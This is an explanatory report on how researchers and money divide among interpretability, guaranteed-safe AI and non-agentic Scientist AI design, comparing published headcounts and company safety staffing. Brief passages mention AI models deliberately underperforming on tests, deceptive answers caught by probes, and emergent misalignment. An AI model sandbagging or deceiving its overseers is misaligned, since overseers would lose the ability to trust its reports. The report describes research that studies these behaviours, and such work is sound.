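# How money and researchers divide among interpretability, guaranteed-safe AI and non-agentic AI design

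## What are the three kinds of research, and what does it mean to measure them?

Technical AI safety is research on keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious unintended harm. These systems are mostly large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a training process adjusts, rather than on rules that a programmer writes. Because nobody chose those numbers individually, people can't tell by reading them why the network gives a particular answer or what it will do in a situation its developers never tested.

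Three lines of research respond to this difficulty. Interpretability is the study of how trained networks work internally. Guaranteed-safe AI puts a checker between an AI system and the world, and the checker lets an output through only with a mathematical guarantee that it meets a safety requirement. Non-agentic design means building systems that answer questions, give explanations or estimate probabilities without having goals of their own.

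People compare the three partly because the two design approaches could serve as insurance. If society starts to rely on a powerful network before anyone can understand its internal workings, people might still contain it using a proof about its outputs or an independent estimate of harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) come close to this argument in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They write that their kind of guarantee holds even for a system that stays uninterpretable, but they treat the approaches as one portfolio and don't say when interpretability will mature.

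No audited total exists for the people or money in any of the three fields. Published figures come from lists and estimates, and two careful analysts can reach very different numbers if they define a field differently or count in different units.

### Interpretability: tracing a circuit

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. As it processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a grammatical role, and then look for how these patterns cause one another. They call a set of linked patterns that carries out a task a "circuit".

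A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" might have memorised the pairing of Dallas and Austin from its training text, or it might work in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital. To find out, a researcher first breaks the model's activations down into separate patterns and looks for one that is active when the text concerns Texas. Next she traces which earlier patterns feed it and which later ones it feeds. She then tests the tracing by overwriting the Texas pattern with the one for California and letting the model finish the sentence. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the model was using the Texas step. The example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, where the swap had that effect.

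Mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineers the computations inside a trained network. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, defines reverse engineering as splitting the model into interacting components, describing formally what they compute, and confirming their causal effects. Researchers hope that someone with a model's circuit diagram can predict how the model will act in new situations and audit it with high confidence. Many people also use "interpretability" more broadly, for all work that reads or edits a model's internals.

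### Guaranteed-safe AI: a gatekeeper with a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed-safe AI by three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a full proof or something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of failure.

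In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a publicly funded British programme, Ammann mentions a neural network that controls a power grid. The world model would be equations for how generators, lines and demand respond to the controller's commands, with a margin for what nobody can predict. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay within a set band. It may be too hard to prove directly that the network always keeps to the band, so an AI system searches instead for a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property. The classic kind is a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state of the grid a number, rather like stored energy, that must keep falling as the grid evolves. If it does, disturbances die away. Finding such a function is hard, but checking one takes far less computation, and a small program that people trust can do it.

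The gatekeeper builds on this. The controller proposes a command, which reaches the grid only after the checker confirms that the certificate covers it. Dalrymple and colleagues add a simpler backup controller in case something fails, since switching off a controller mid-operation can be dangerous (their example is a moving car).

The obvious objection is that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe relative to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance of one in ten thousand per step, the assurance falls to about 90% after a thousand steps. A stronger objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough at all. They reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that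 a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair point, but an accurate model of human behaviour is still hard to write.

### Non-agentic design: estimating harm without pursuing goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trace the danger of advanced AI to agency, which they divide into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the ability to act on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most of the ways people could lose control of the system.

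Scientist AI is a proposed system that is intelligent but has no goals. Its only action is to output a probability. One component generates theories that could explain the available data and weights each theory by how simple it is and how well it fits the data. Another component takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories.

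Such a system can act as a guardrail on an agent built by someone else. In an example with invented numbers, an AI agent that tidies a hospital's computers proposes deleting a folder. The guardrail assigns a 90% probability to the theory that the folder holds old copies, in which case deleting it has a 0.1% chance of harming a patient. It assigns the other 10% to the theory that the folder holds the only record of some patients' allergies, in which case the chance of harm is 50%. The weighted average is about 5.1%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion if the hospital has set its limit at 1%. A system that used only the more likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed the deletion.

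A question-answering system may not stay free of agency once people use it. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. Even an honest forecast can change the event it forecasts. Their remedies include keeping no memory between queries and asking about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no effect. In the short term, they plan to make a guardrail by further training an existing language model, and in the long term, to train a system from scratch.

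### What the units measure

Suppose a public funder announces £5m in 2024 for research on verified controllers. Later that year it awards £3m of it to one university for a three-year project starting in January 2025. Four academics each spend half their working time on the project. By the end of 2025 the group has published two papers, but the university has paid out only £600,000 because equipment arrived late. How large was the project in 2025?

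| Unit | What it counts | The invented project in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Anyone who works on the subject, however little | 4 |
| Full-time equivalent (FTE) | One person's full working time for a year | 2 |
| Paper | Publications | 2 |
| Grant | Separate awards | 1 running, none new |
| Commitment | Money announced for a purpose | £5m, announced in 2024 |
| Award | Money contracted to a recipient | £3m, or £1m a year if spread evenly |
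| Spend | Money paid out | £0.6m |

Every row is correct, but it is misleading to compare one field's headcount with another's full-time equivalents, or money a government has committed with money a charity has paid.

Estimating the number of researchers from funding is also risky. The award supports six FTE-years of work over three years, at £500,000 per FTE-year. An analyst who assumed £250,000 would infer twelve FTE-years and report a team of four full-time people, twice the true figure. The award also covers costs such as equipment, computing and university overheads, and their share varies from project to project.

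Papers are public, but one paper can belong to several fields, which complicates counting them. Arb Research's survey lists *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, under three agendas: character training, emergent misalignment (in which narrow training on a bad task makes a model behave badly in general) and model diffing, which compares a model before and after further training. Only model diffing is in the survey's interpretability section.

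Researchers are also hard to assign to a single field. An organisation count estimates each organisation's staff and gives the organisation one category, so it puts the one interpretability researcher at a verification institute in the wrong field. An agenda count estimates the FTEs working on each line of research, so one person can appear several times. Arb Research, for example, lists Jack Lindsey under character training, model diffing and sparse coding, which breaks activations into separate patterns. General-support grants cause a similar problem for counting money, because they go to an organisation as a whole and anyone who assigns one to a field has to guess how the recipient divided it.

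### Cases that fall on the border

**Probes and steering.** A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, for instance to flag deceptive answers. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, to alter its behaviour. Both techniques work on the network's internals without requiring anyone to understand a circuit, so they count as interpretability in the wide sense but mostly fall outside mechanistic interpretability. Arb Research lists deception probes in its survey's interpretability section, which it admits "isn't very conceptually clean". It lists an entry on steering under black-box safety, even though its definition of steering includes manipulating internal representations. A total based on the survey's headings will therefore include the probes and omit that steering work.

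Some researchers want to build models that are interpretable by design, so that people can read their reasoning without having to analyze a trained network. Bengio and colleagues claim this property for Scientist AI, whose theories would be statements about cause and effect in ordinary or formal language. They grant that the neural network computing the answers would often remain opaque. An analyst who sorts projects by their stated aims could count this work as interpretability research, but one who counts only work that examines trained networks would exclude it.

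In a harder variant, researchers extract an algorithm from a trained network and turn it into code that a verifier can check. The extraction is interpretability and the checking is formal verification. Dalrymple and colleagues first describe this idea as a complement to their other verification methods, and later as an alternative to guaranteed-safe AI, because a proof about the extracted policy uses no separate world model.

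**Formal verification of ordinary software.** Engineers were proving properties of programs long before anyone spoke of guaranteed-safe AI. Counting all of that work would make the field look far larger than it is, but some of it belongs in the count. Dalrymple and colleagues include among their examples a language model that translates code from the programming language C to another, Rust, with a proof that the two versions behave alike. The "world model" in that example consists only of conditions on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can do. Ammann also names cybersecurity as her programme's initial focus, having concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

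The definition suggests a workable test: whether the verifier checks an AI system's output. AI-written code that must be proved correct meets this test, but a hand-written operating system with a proof of correctness does not. The test still includes much work meant to improve software rather than to contain a dangerous AI, and a grant's title may not show which purpose the work has.

Scientist AI looks like a marginal case of guaranteed-safe AI by the criteria of Dalrymple and colleagues, even though they list Bengio's 2024 agenda among the central examples and Bengio is one of their co-authors. Scientist AI has a world model, and its guardrail is a gatekeeper that compares a probability with a threshold, whereas the power-grid checker examines a certificate. Its estimates approach the correct value as computing power grows, and the definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows asymptotic guarantees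 of this sort. But Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof concise enough for people to check). Asymptotic convergence by itself rates a 6, and they write that strong guarantees need at least an 8.

Scientist AI fits better under non-agentic design, because its distinguishing aim is an AI without goals. The choice has a large effect on the figures. Putting it under guaranteed-safe AI instead moves all of LawZero, the nonprofit that develops it, from one field to the other, and putting it under both counts LawZero twice in any total. The short-term guardrail, a language model retrained to flag harmful actions, looks much like the classifiers and monitors that Arb Research files as "safeguards", so a headcount that sorts people by technique could put its builders in neither field.

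## How many researchers do the published headcounts find in each field?

Two published headcounts cover all of technical AI safety and divide it finely enough to compare the three fields. Stephen McAleese listed organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), and Arb Research listed research agendas in its yearly survey. Both show far more people in interpretability than in the other two fields, but their numbers differ greatly. The table shows the totals from their published rows.

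| Field | Organisation count, September 2025 (FTEs) | Agenda count, November 2025 (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (wide sense) | 122 | 384–934 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 1 | 10–100 |
| Non-agentic design | 10 | 1–10 |

### The organisation count

To find out how fast AI safety was growing, McAleese listed the technical safety organisations he could find and gave each a founding year, a single category and an estimate of its FTEs. He made each estimate by checking the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and who was producing its research, then making what he calls "an intuitive guess". For the large AI companies he also used research agendas and publications, and he tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

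McAleese's first total was 645 FTEs at 70 organisations, including 620 at organisations that were still active. A reader then noticed that the nonprofit Apart Research had two rows, one with 10 FTEs and one with 40. McAleese called this a mistake, and the corrected table has a single row with 30. The corrected total is 629, including 604 at active organisations. The post still gives the number of organisations as 70, and the bottom of the table still shows 645 FTEs, but the table now has 69 rows that add up to 629, so the calculations below use those figures. In 2022 he had estimated about 300 technical FTEs.

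Ten of the rows carry the label "Interpretability".

| Organisation | Founded | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **122** |

That is 20% of the active FTEs. Only the miscellaneous category is larger, with 190. Evaluations, meaning tests of what models can and will do, come next with 100, followed by large language model safety research with 82. McAleese's summary lists language-model safety among the top three categories by both organisations and FTEs, but in the rows of his table it is in the top three only by organisations and is fourth by FTEs.

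The other two fields barely appear. One row, labelled "Provably safe AI", lists 1 FTE at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British public funder that runs the Safeguarded AI programme. LawZero has 10 FTEs, but McAleese files it under miscellaneous research, so his category totals don't show non-agentic design separately.

### Rows that distort the totals

Each organisation gets one category, so a large organisation with mixed work can substantially change a field's total. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although the company also has safety teams for evaluations, control and character training. None of Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs count as interpretability, because McAleese labels the whole company miscellaneous. Those 30 include DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which McAleese gave as his example when a reader asked whom he had included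 at the companies.

These two rows alone leave a wide range for interpretability. If none of the Anthropic FTEs belonged in interpretability, the field would have 82 FTEs, or 14% of the active total. If all of Anthropic's and DeepMind's did, it would have 152, or 25%. Neither extreme is plausible, and the errors partly cancel, so 122 may be a reasonable figure for the organisations on the list, though only by luck.

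The same problem affects smaller rows. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, is listed with 50 FTEs under evaluations, although its staff also publish work on using a model's activations to detect whether it is deliberately underperforming on a test. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, is listed with 5 FTEs under language-model safety. The previous edition of Arb Research's survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), listed 6 FTEs for EleutherAI's interpretability work alone.

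The distortion is much worse for guaranteed-safe AI because the starting figure is so small. ARIA is mainly a funder, and its single FTE leaves out the teams that do the research with its grants. Any of those teams that have their own rows are counted under other headings. For example, Arb Research lists ARIA among the funders of LawZero's Scientist AI, but McAleese's table puts LawZero under miscellaneous research. Arb's survey also names several other participants in guaranteed-safe AI, including Atlas Computing and the Beneficial AI Foundation, which are both missing from McAleese's table. Two more participants it names are Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell. McAleese lists Tegmark's group under interpretability and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, with 10 FTEs, under the safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

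As labeled, his table gives a ratio of 122 to 1 between interpretability and guaranteed-safe AI. Moving the Tegmark and Russell groups into guaranteed-safe AI would make it 117 to 16, or about 7 to 1. That would overcorrect, since both groups do plenty of other work. But the ratio depends so heavily on how two groups are classified that it shouldn't carry much weight in any argument about neglect.

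### Who is missing from the list

The most serious objection to McAleese's list came from a reader who works on technical safety in academia. The reader argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety, and so had missed many researchers who do relevant work at institutions that don't use the label. The reader accepted that some staff at safety organisations do other things, but expected the missing people to outnumber them, and suggested looking first at Chinese research institutes.

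McAleese agreed that he was using one quantity as a proxy for the other. He said his count would miss, for example, someone who thinks of herself as a language-model researcher and splits her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He might add an "other" category to allow for such people. He also said he used Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites himself to estimate staff numbers.

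The objection applies to the three fields unequally. McAleese's interpretability rows include two university groups, Bau's and Tegmark's, with 17 FTEs between them. Arb Research's interpretability lists include other academics whose groups have no row, such as Yonatan Belinkov, Christopher Potts and Martin Wattenberg. Only one row in McAleese's table is for a Chinese university, and it covers Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University. Formal verification is an older academic subject, and its practitioners have even less reason to call their employer an AI safety organisation. The 2024 edition of the survey names Ohad Kammar and Alessandro Abate under guaranteed-safe AI, and neither has a row. McAleese's table probably misses people in both fields, and quite possibly a larger share in guaranteed-safe AI.

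Another reader pointed out that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising. In 2022 he estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 model puts that number at more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who were already in the field, today's true total may be 50–100% higher than his count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed how he models past years. The old model assumed that an organisation starts with one person and grows steadily, whereas the new one gives it its present staff from the year it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. Some of the increase comes from that assumption rather than from newly found researchers, so the reader's estimate is probably too high if it rests on the revisions alone.

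Guesses about staff can also be too high. In a comment on the 2022 count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a reader went through each non-technical organisation and cut their total from 93 to about 55. He thought, for instance, that the forecasting group Epoch had about 3 relevant FTEs, while McAleese had estimated 10. His correction covers only the non-technical figures, but McAleese also produced the technical ones by guessing staff numbers from outside the organisations.

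### The agenda count

Arb Research's 2025 survey covers work published between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025. It divides this work into roughly 70 agendas and gives an estimate of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most of them. The team collected more than 3,000 links, used a language model to filter and sort them provisionally, then reviewed the results by hand. They spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and describe themselves as "not specialists in almost any of it". Before publishing, they asked ten friends in the field to review the draft and fifty technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

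The account of methods is candid and detailed about papers, but it doesn't explain how the team arrived at the FTE bands. Most of the bands are also very wide. The survey's section on "white-box safety", its name for interpretability, has fourteen entries:

| Entry | FTEs | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts | 50–100 | 11 |
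| Data attribution | 30–60 | 12 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Other interpretability | 30–60 | 19 |
| Activation engineering | 20–100 | 15 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 | 9 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 11 |
| Learning dynamics | 10–50 | 14 |
| Representation structure | 10–50 | 13 |
| Model diffing | 10–30 | 9 |
| Causal abstractions | 10–30 | 3 |
| Human inductive biases | 4 | 6 |
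| **Sum** | **384–934** | **202** |

Guaranteed-safe AI has a single entry with 10–100 FTEs and 5 outputs. Scientist AI has one with 1–10 FTEs and 2 outputs.

Some of the fourteen entries count as interpretability only under a broad definition. Data attribution traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples, and the entry on human inductive biases covers similarities between how people and networks learn. A count of mechanistic interpretability alone might include only reverse engineering, sparse coding and causal abstractions (which test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm). Those three total 160–330 FTEs.

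The sum for the whole section is also too high because some people are listed under several entries. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, appears in five of the fourteen. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and other interpretability list the same ten names in the same order and give the same range of 30–60. This looks like a copying error, and the website version, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), repeats the list. The names fit the entry for other interpretability better, since its outputs include an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers. If the range was copied along with the names, one of the two may not be a real estimate, and dropping it would reduce the section's sum to 354–874.

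The lists of names allow a rough check for double counting. The fourteen entries name 102 different people a total of 125 times. If the whole workforce overlapped to the same degree, the sum would shrink by 18%, to about 310–760 FTEs. This correction is crude because the survey lists prominent researchers, who probably work on more topics than doctoral students do. The FTE estimates would also need no correction if the survey team had divided each person's time between agendas, but nothing in the survey indicates that they did.

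Double-counting also occurs between fields. Arb Research lists LawZero as a participant in guaranteed-safe AI and gives LawZero's Scientist AI a separate entry.

The totals also omit some related work. McAleese counts Transluce, which builds AI tools that explain other AI systems, as interpretability, but Arb Research places Transluce's work under "make AI solve it", with 15–30 FTEs. Arb's theory category includes a small agenda, with 1–10 FTEs, that seeks formal, machine-checkable explanations of neural networks and could belong to either interpretability or guaranteed-safe AI. It also includes an agenda, with 5–10 FTEs, that tries to prove that safety methods work in the limit of unlimited resources. These additions are small next to interpretability's total, but either theory agenda, at the top of its range, would double the low-end estimate for guaranteed-safe AI.

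A complaint about the papers listed in the survey is another reason for caution. Someone from AE Studio reported that three titles in the company's entry matched no real paper, although the links led to real ones, and that a listed critique didn't exist. This person suspected that a language model had invented them. Arb Research has since replaced the titles. The errors were in a list of outputs and don't show that any FTE band is wrong, but they do show that the manual check missed mistakes.

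### How far the ratio can move

Published headcounts range from 384 to 934 for interpretability and from 10 to 100 for guaranteed-safe AI. Interpretability could therefore have anywhere from about 4 to about 93 times as many researchers.

The two ratios differ by a factor of 24, mostly because the size of the smaller field, guaranteed-safe AI, is more uncertain. Its highest total is 10 times its lowest, while interpretability's highest is only 2.4 times its lowest. A careful list of everyone working on guaranteed-safe AI, perhaps a few dozen names, would narrow the range more than any further counting of interpretability researchers.

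Taking the middle of each band doesn't help much either, because the ratio depends on which kind of middle is used. The arithmetic midpoints are 659 and 55, a ratio of 12 to 1. For a band as wide as 10–100, many people would prefer the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ends), which is suitable if the true number is as likely to be three times higher as three times lower. The geometric means are about 599 and 32, a ratio of 19 to 1. Neither choice is more correct, since Arb Research doesn't say what probability it attaches to its bands.

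If interpretability is defined more narrowly as the three mechanistic entries, it has between 1.6 and 33 times as many researchers as guaranteed-safe AI. Reverse engineering alone has a band of 100–200, and the low end of that band is no larger than the high end for guaranteed-safe AI, so the two could be the same size. That seems unlikely, because the survey lists 33 outputs for reverse engineering and 5 for guaranteed-safe AI.

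The ratio of interpretability to Scientist AI researchers is even less certain. Interpretability has 384–934 FTEs and Scientist AI has 1–10, so the ratio could be anywhere between 38 to 1 and 934 to 1. McAleese's estimate of 10 FTEs at LawZero is at the top of the Scientist AI range, which favours the lower ratio.

### Why the two counts disagree

The two counts mostly agree where they cover the same small group, so bad guesses may not explain the gap between 122 and at least 384 FTEs. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had entries for several individual organisations, which can be compared directly with McAleese's figures.

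| Group | 2024 survey (FTEs) | Organisation count, 2025 (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Cadenza Labs | 3 | 3 |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 10 |
| EleutherAI | 6 (interpretability only) | 5 (all safety work) |
| Transluce | 6 | 15 |

Transluce is the exception, but it was new in 2024 and may simply have grown. Insiders' estimates are sometimes close to outsiders'. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gave Alex Altair's research group, Dovetail, a band of 1–10, and Altair commented that he would call it 2, averaged over the year. McAleese's 2025 table lists 5.

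So poor guesses about small groups can't account for most of the gap. The two counts include different people. Arb Research counts university researchers and company staff under its agendas wherever they work, while McAleese includes them only if there is an organisation to attach them to, and then puts many of them under another heading. The agenda count is also much broader. The lower ends of its bands for every kind of safety work add up to about 1,600 FTEs, against McAleese's 604. About 500 of the 1,600 are company staff who adjust models' behaviour after initial training, a group that McAleese mostly leaves out.

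The counts differ less in their shares than in their totals. Interpretability accounts for 23% of the low-end sum in the agenda count, or 34% without the 500 company staff, and for 20% of McAleese's active FTEs. As a rough estimate, interpretability makes up between a fifth and a third of technical safety research. The counts don't support a similar estimate for guaranteed-safe AI. Its share is 0.2% in McAleese's table and 0.6% in the low-end sum, but would be several times larger at the upper end of its band.

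### What changed between editions

McAleese's published totals rose from about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 to 604 in 2025, or 26% a year. This overstates growth because the 2025 list is more complete. His own fitted curve for 2010 to 2025 gives 21% a year. In the 2025 table, the organisations that existed by 2022 have 386 FTEs, and growth from 386 to 604 would be 16% a year. This understates growth because it uses those organisations' 2025 staff to estimate the 2022 total. The true rate for organisations of this kind is probably between 16% and 26%.

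The same method gives interpretability 57 FTEs in 2022 (Anthropic and the two university groups) and 122 in 2025, raising the field's share from 15% to 20%. All 65 additional FTEs come from seven organisations founded in 2023 or later, and Goodfire accounts for 29 of them. Because the method assumes no growth inside existing organisations, it cannot show whether Anthropic's team expanded. The two smaller fields have counts of zero in 2022 because ARIA and LawZero both joined the table later. Those zeros are also an artefact, since people were working on the ideas before either organisation was listed.

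Arb Research's editions are hard to use for measuring a trend because their categories keep changing. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, assigned each piece of work to exactly one cluster. By 2025, work could appear in several places, so adding up the entries can count the same work more than once. The research agendas change too. Gavin Leech, one of the 2023 edition's authors, wrote that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field.

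Between 2024 and 2025 some entries can be matched.

| Line of work | 2024 edition (FTEs) | 2025 edition (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability / reverse engineering | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Causal abstractions | 1–10 | 10–30 |
| Learning dynamics | 10+ | 10–50 |
| Activation engineering | 10+ | 20–100 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–50 | 10–100 |
| Scientist AI | no separate band | 1–10 |

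Sparse coding shows the clearest rise, because its two headcount ranges overlap only at 50. Yet 2025 was also the year Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, the main tool for sparse coding, and said it would give them lower priority. The survey may have coincided with the field's peak, or a burst of papers from work begun earlier may have influenced the estimate.

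For guaranteed-safe AI, only the upper end of the range rose, which could equally mean that the field grew or that the team became less sure of its estimate. The definition also changed. Yoshua Bengio was the first name listed under guaranteed-safe AI in 2024, but in 2025 he appeared under the new entry for Scientist AI, and LawZero was added to the guaranteed-safe list.

The seven entries under the 2024 heading "Interpretability" have lower ends that sum to 129 FTEs, and the five 2025 entries that match entries under that heading sum to 220. Some of this large increase comes from a more thorough search, since the team spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025. The full 2025 total of 384 FTEs doesn't show that the field tripled, because it also includes three entries from other parts of the 2024 survey and six, worth 124 FTEs, that match nothing under the old heading.

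The survey had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research gives two reasons for the increase: "We looked harder and the field has grown." It estimates growth at around 20% a year but doesn't show a calculation. If that is right, growth accounts for about 60 of the 500 links added between 2024 and 2025, and the harder search, along with changes in scope, explains most of the other 440.

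The survey year ends on 30 November, so the 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of October 2026. It predates nearly everything that happened in the field in 2026.

### Papers and trainees

Paper counts are a limited substitute for the guesses about staff. The closest thing to a field-wide count is the survey's own list of outputs, which has 202 for interpretability, 5 for guaranteed-safe AI and 2 for Scientist AI. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts papers by research area more systematically, but covers only those from leading AI companies.

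At least nine titles among the 202 outputs appear under two or more of the fourteen interpretability entries, and removing the repeats leaves about 192. The two outputs for Scientist AI are Bengio and colleagues' proposal and *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, which concerns "AI scientist systems". Judging by the title, these are programs that automate research, which is close to the opposite of a system that takes no actions. The paper may have been listed there because of the shared word "scientist".

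A ratio of about 40 papers to 1 falls within the range of 4 to 93 for FTEs, but it isn't independent evidence, because the same team chose the papers and estimated the people, presumably with the papers in view. Their search method may also favour interpretability. They collected papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two online forums used by safety researchers. A mathematician proving theorems about verified controllers has little reason to use any of those phrases or post on either forum. The resulting coverage of guaranteed-safe AI is thin, with five items in the survey's list, one of them a workshop report.

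Papers also lag behind hiring, so a newly staffed project will have published nothing. Counting trainees would give an earlier signal, since fellows often become researchers the following year. McAleese includes several organisations that train or host researchers, among them MATS, a mentoring programme, with 20 FTEs, and the London Initiative for AI Safety, with 10. He puts both under miscellaneous research and doesn't divide them by subject, so people at MATS who are learning to trace circuits aren't counted towards interpretability, nor those learning to write formal specifications towards guaranteed-safe AI.

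## How much interpretability and safe-design research do the large AI companies do?

Both headcounts rely on guesses about how many people do each kind of research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies could replace those guesses with payroll figures, but none of them appears to publish a safety budget or headcount divided by line of research. They disclose some information in recruitment posts, lists of papers and team names. DeepMind reported spending £1.3 billion in 2024, but Arb Research notes that this is a single figure for the whole company and excludes most of its costs, including the computing for its Gemini models.

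### Safety staff as a share of each company

Olson (2026) asked the large AI companies how many people they had working on safety, and they declined to say. She turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff doing safety work. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, her column (reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*), reports 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), or at most 3.4%. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

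Glass.ai defined safety staff broadly. It included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts, and it counted security work and the protection of users' mental health as safety. But a search of public profiles misses people. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none gave its own figures. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of staff whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. That is a reasonable objection to any count based on job titles, though it would be stronger if Anthropic had given a number.

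In 2025, Arb Research roughly estimated that safety teams made up under 5% of all staff at Anthropic, under 3% at both DeepMind and OpenAI, under 2% at Meta and under 1% at xAI. Matching these figures to companies takes some inference from the other rows of Arb's table. For example, OpenAI is the company whose leaders expect fully automated AI research by March 2028, and Meta is the one with obligations under California's SB 53 but not under the EU's code of practice.

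These are upper limits, and they depend on what counts as a safety team. Meta says it integrates safety into its capabilities research, so a count of separate safety teams will make its share look small even if many of its staff work on safety. The two estimates for Anthropic are compatible if the company had more than 2,380 employees in March 2026, because 119 people would then be less than 5% of its staff. Neither estimate separates interpretability from other safety work.

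### How large are the interpretability teams?

Anthropic's Interpretability team had 18 members in June 2024, according to the company's recruitment post *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, and wanted to hire at least five more senior engineers and two managers. Filling those seven positions would have brought the team to 25 if nobody left. The post also described the borders between Anthropic's teams as porous, so team membership is only a rough guide to who does the research. Job titles don't help much either, because members often switch between research and engineering, and a count of "researchers" alone would miss many of the people the team most wanted to hire.

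McAleese's 40 FTEs were meant to cover all of Anthropic's technical safety research, but he counts them all as interpretability. For that to be right, the interpretability team would have had to more than double in the fifteen months to September 2025. This isn't impossible, since the team was growing quickly in 2024. Arb Research also lists a separate "model psychiatry" team under Jack Lindsey, who led the study with the Dallas example. Whether that team belongs in the interpretability total depends on how interpretability is defined.

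Job advertisements are weaker evidence. Epoch AI notes that vacancies show the roles a company is trying to fill, not its current staff, so a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or brand new. A count of advertisements can also include posts that aren't open. Anthropic, for example, advertised for expressions of interest in the post of *Research Manager, Interpretability*, which wasn't open, while saying that the team was "actively growing" in other roles.

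The evidence is less direct for DeepMind. Its mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, listed eight authors on its 2025 report on sparse autoencoders. McAleese estimated that the whole company had 30 technical safety staff, but a reader replied that the true number was above 40.

OpenAI has an interpretability team within its Safety Systems group, according to Arb Research, which doesn't give the team's size. An older figure, for all staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company. He told Fortune (2024) in August that their number had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

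| Date | Company | Group | People | Who gave the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Interpretability team | 18 | The company |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | AGI safety staff | about 16 | A former employee |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Authors of the sparse autoencoder report | 8 | The report's author list |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Technical safety staff | 30 | McAleese |
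| September 2025 | Anthropic | Technical safety staff | 40 | McAleese |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | All safety staff, broadly defined | 119 | Glass.ai, disputed by Anthropic |

Only Anthropic's figure of 18 is a company's own statement about an interpretability team, and it is more than two years old.

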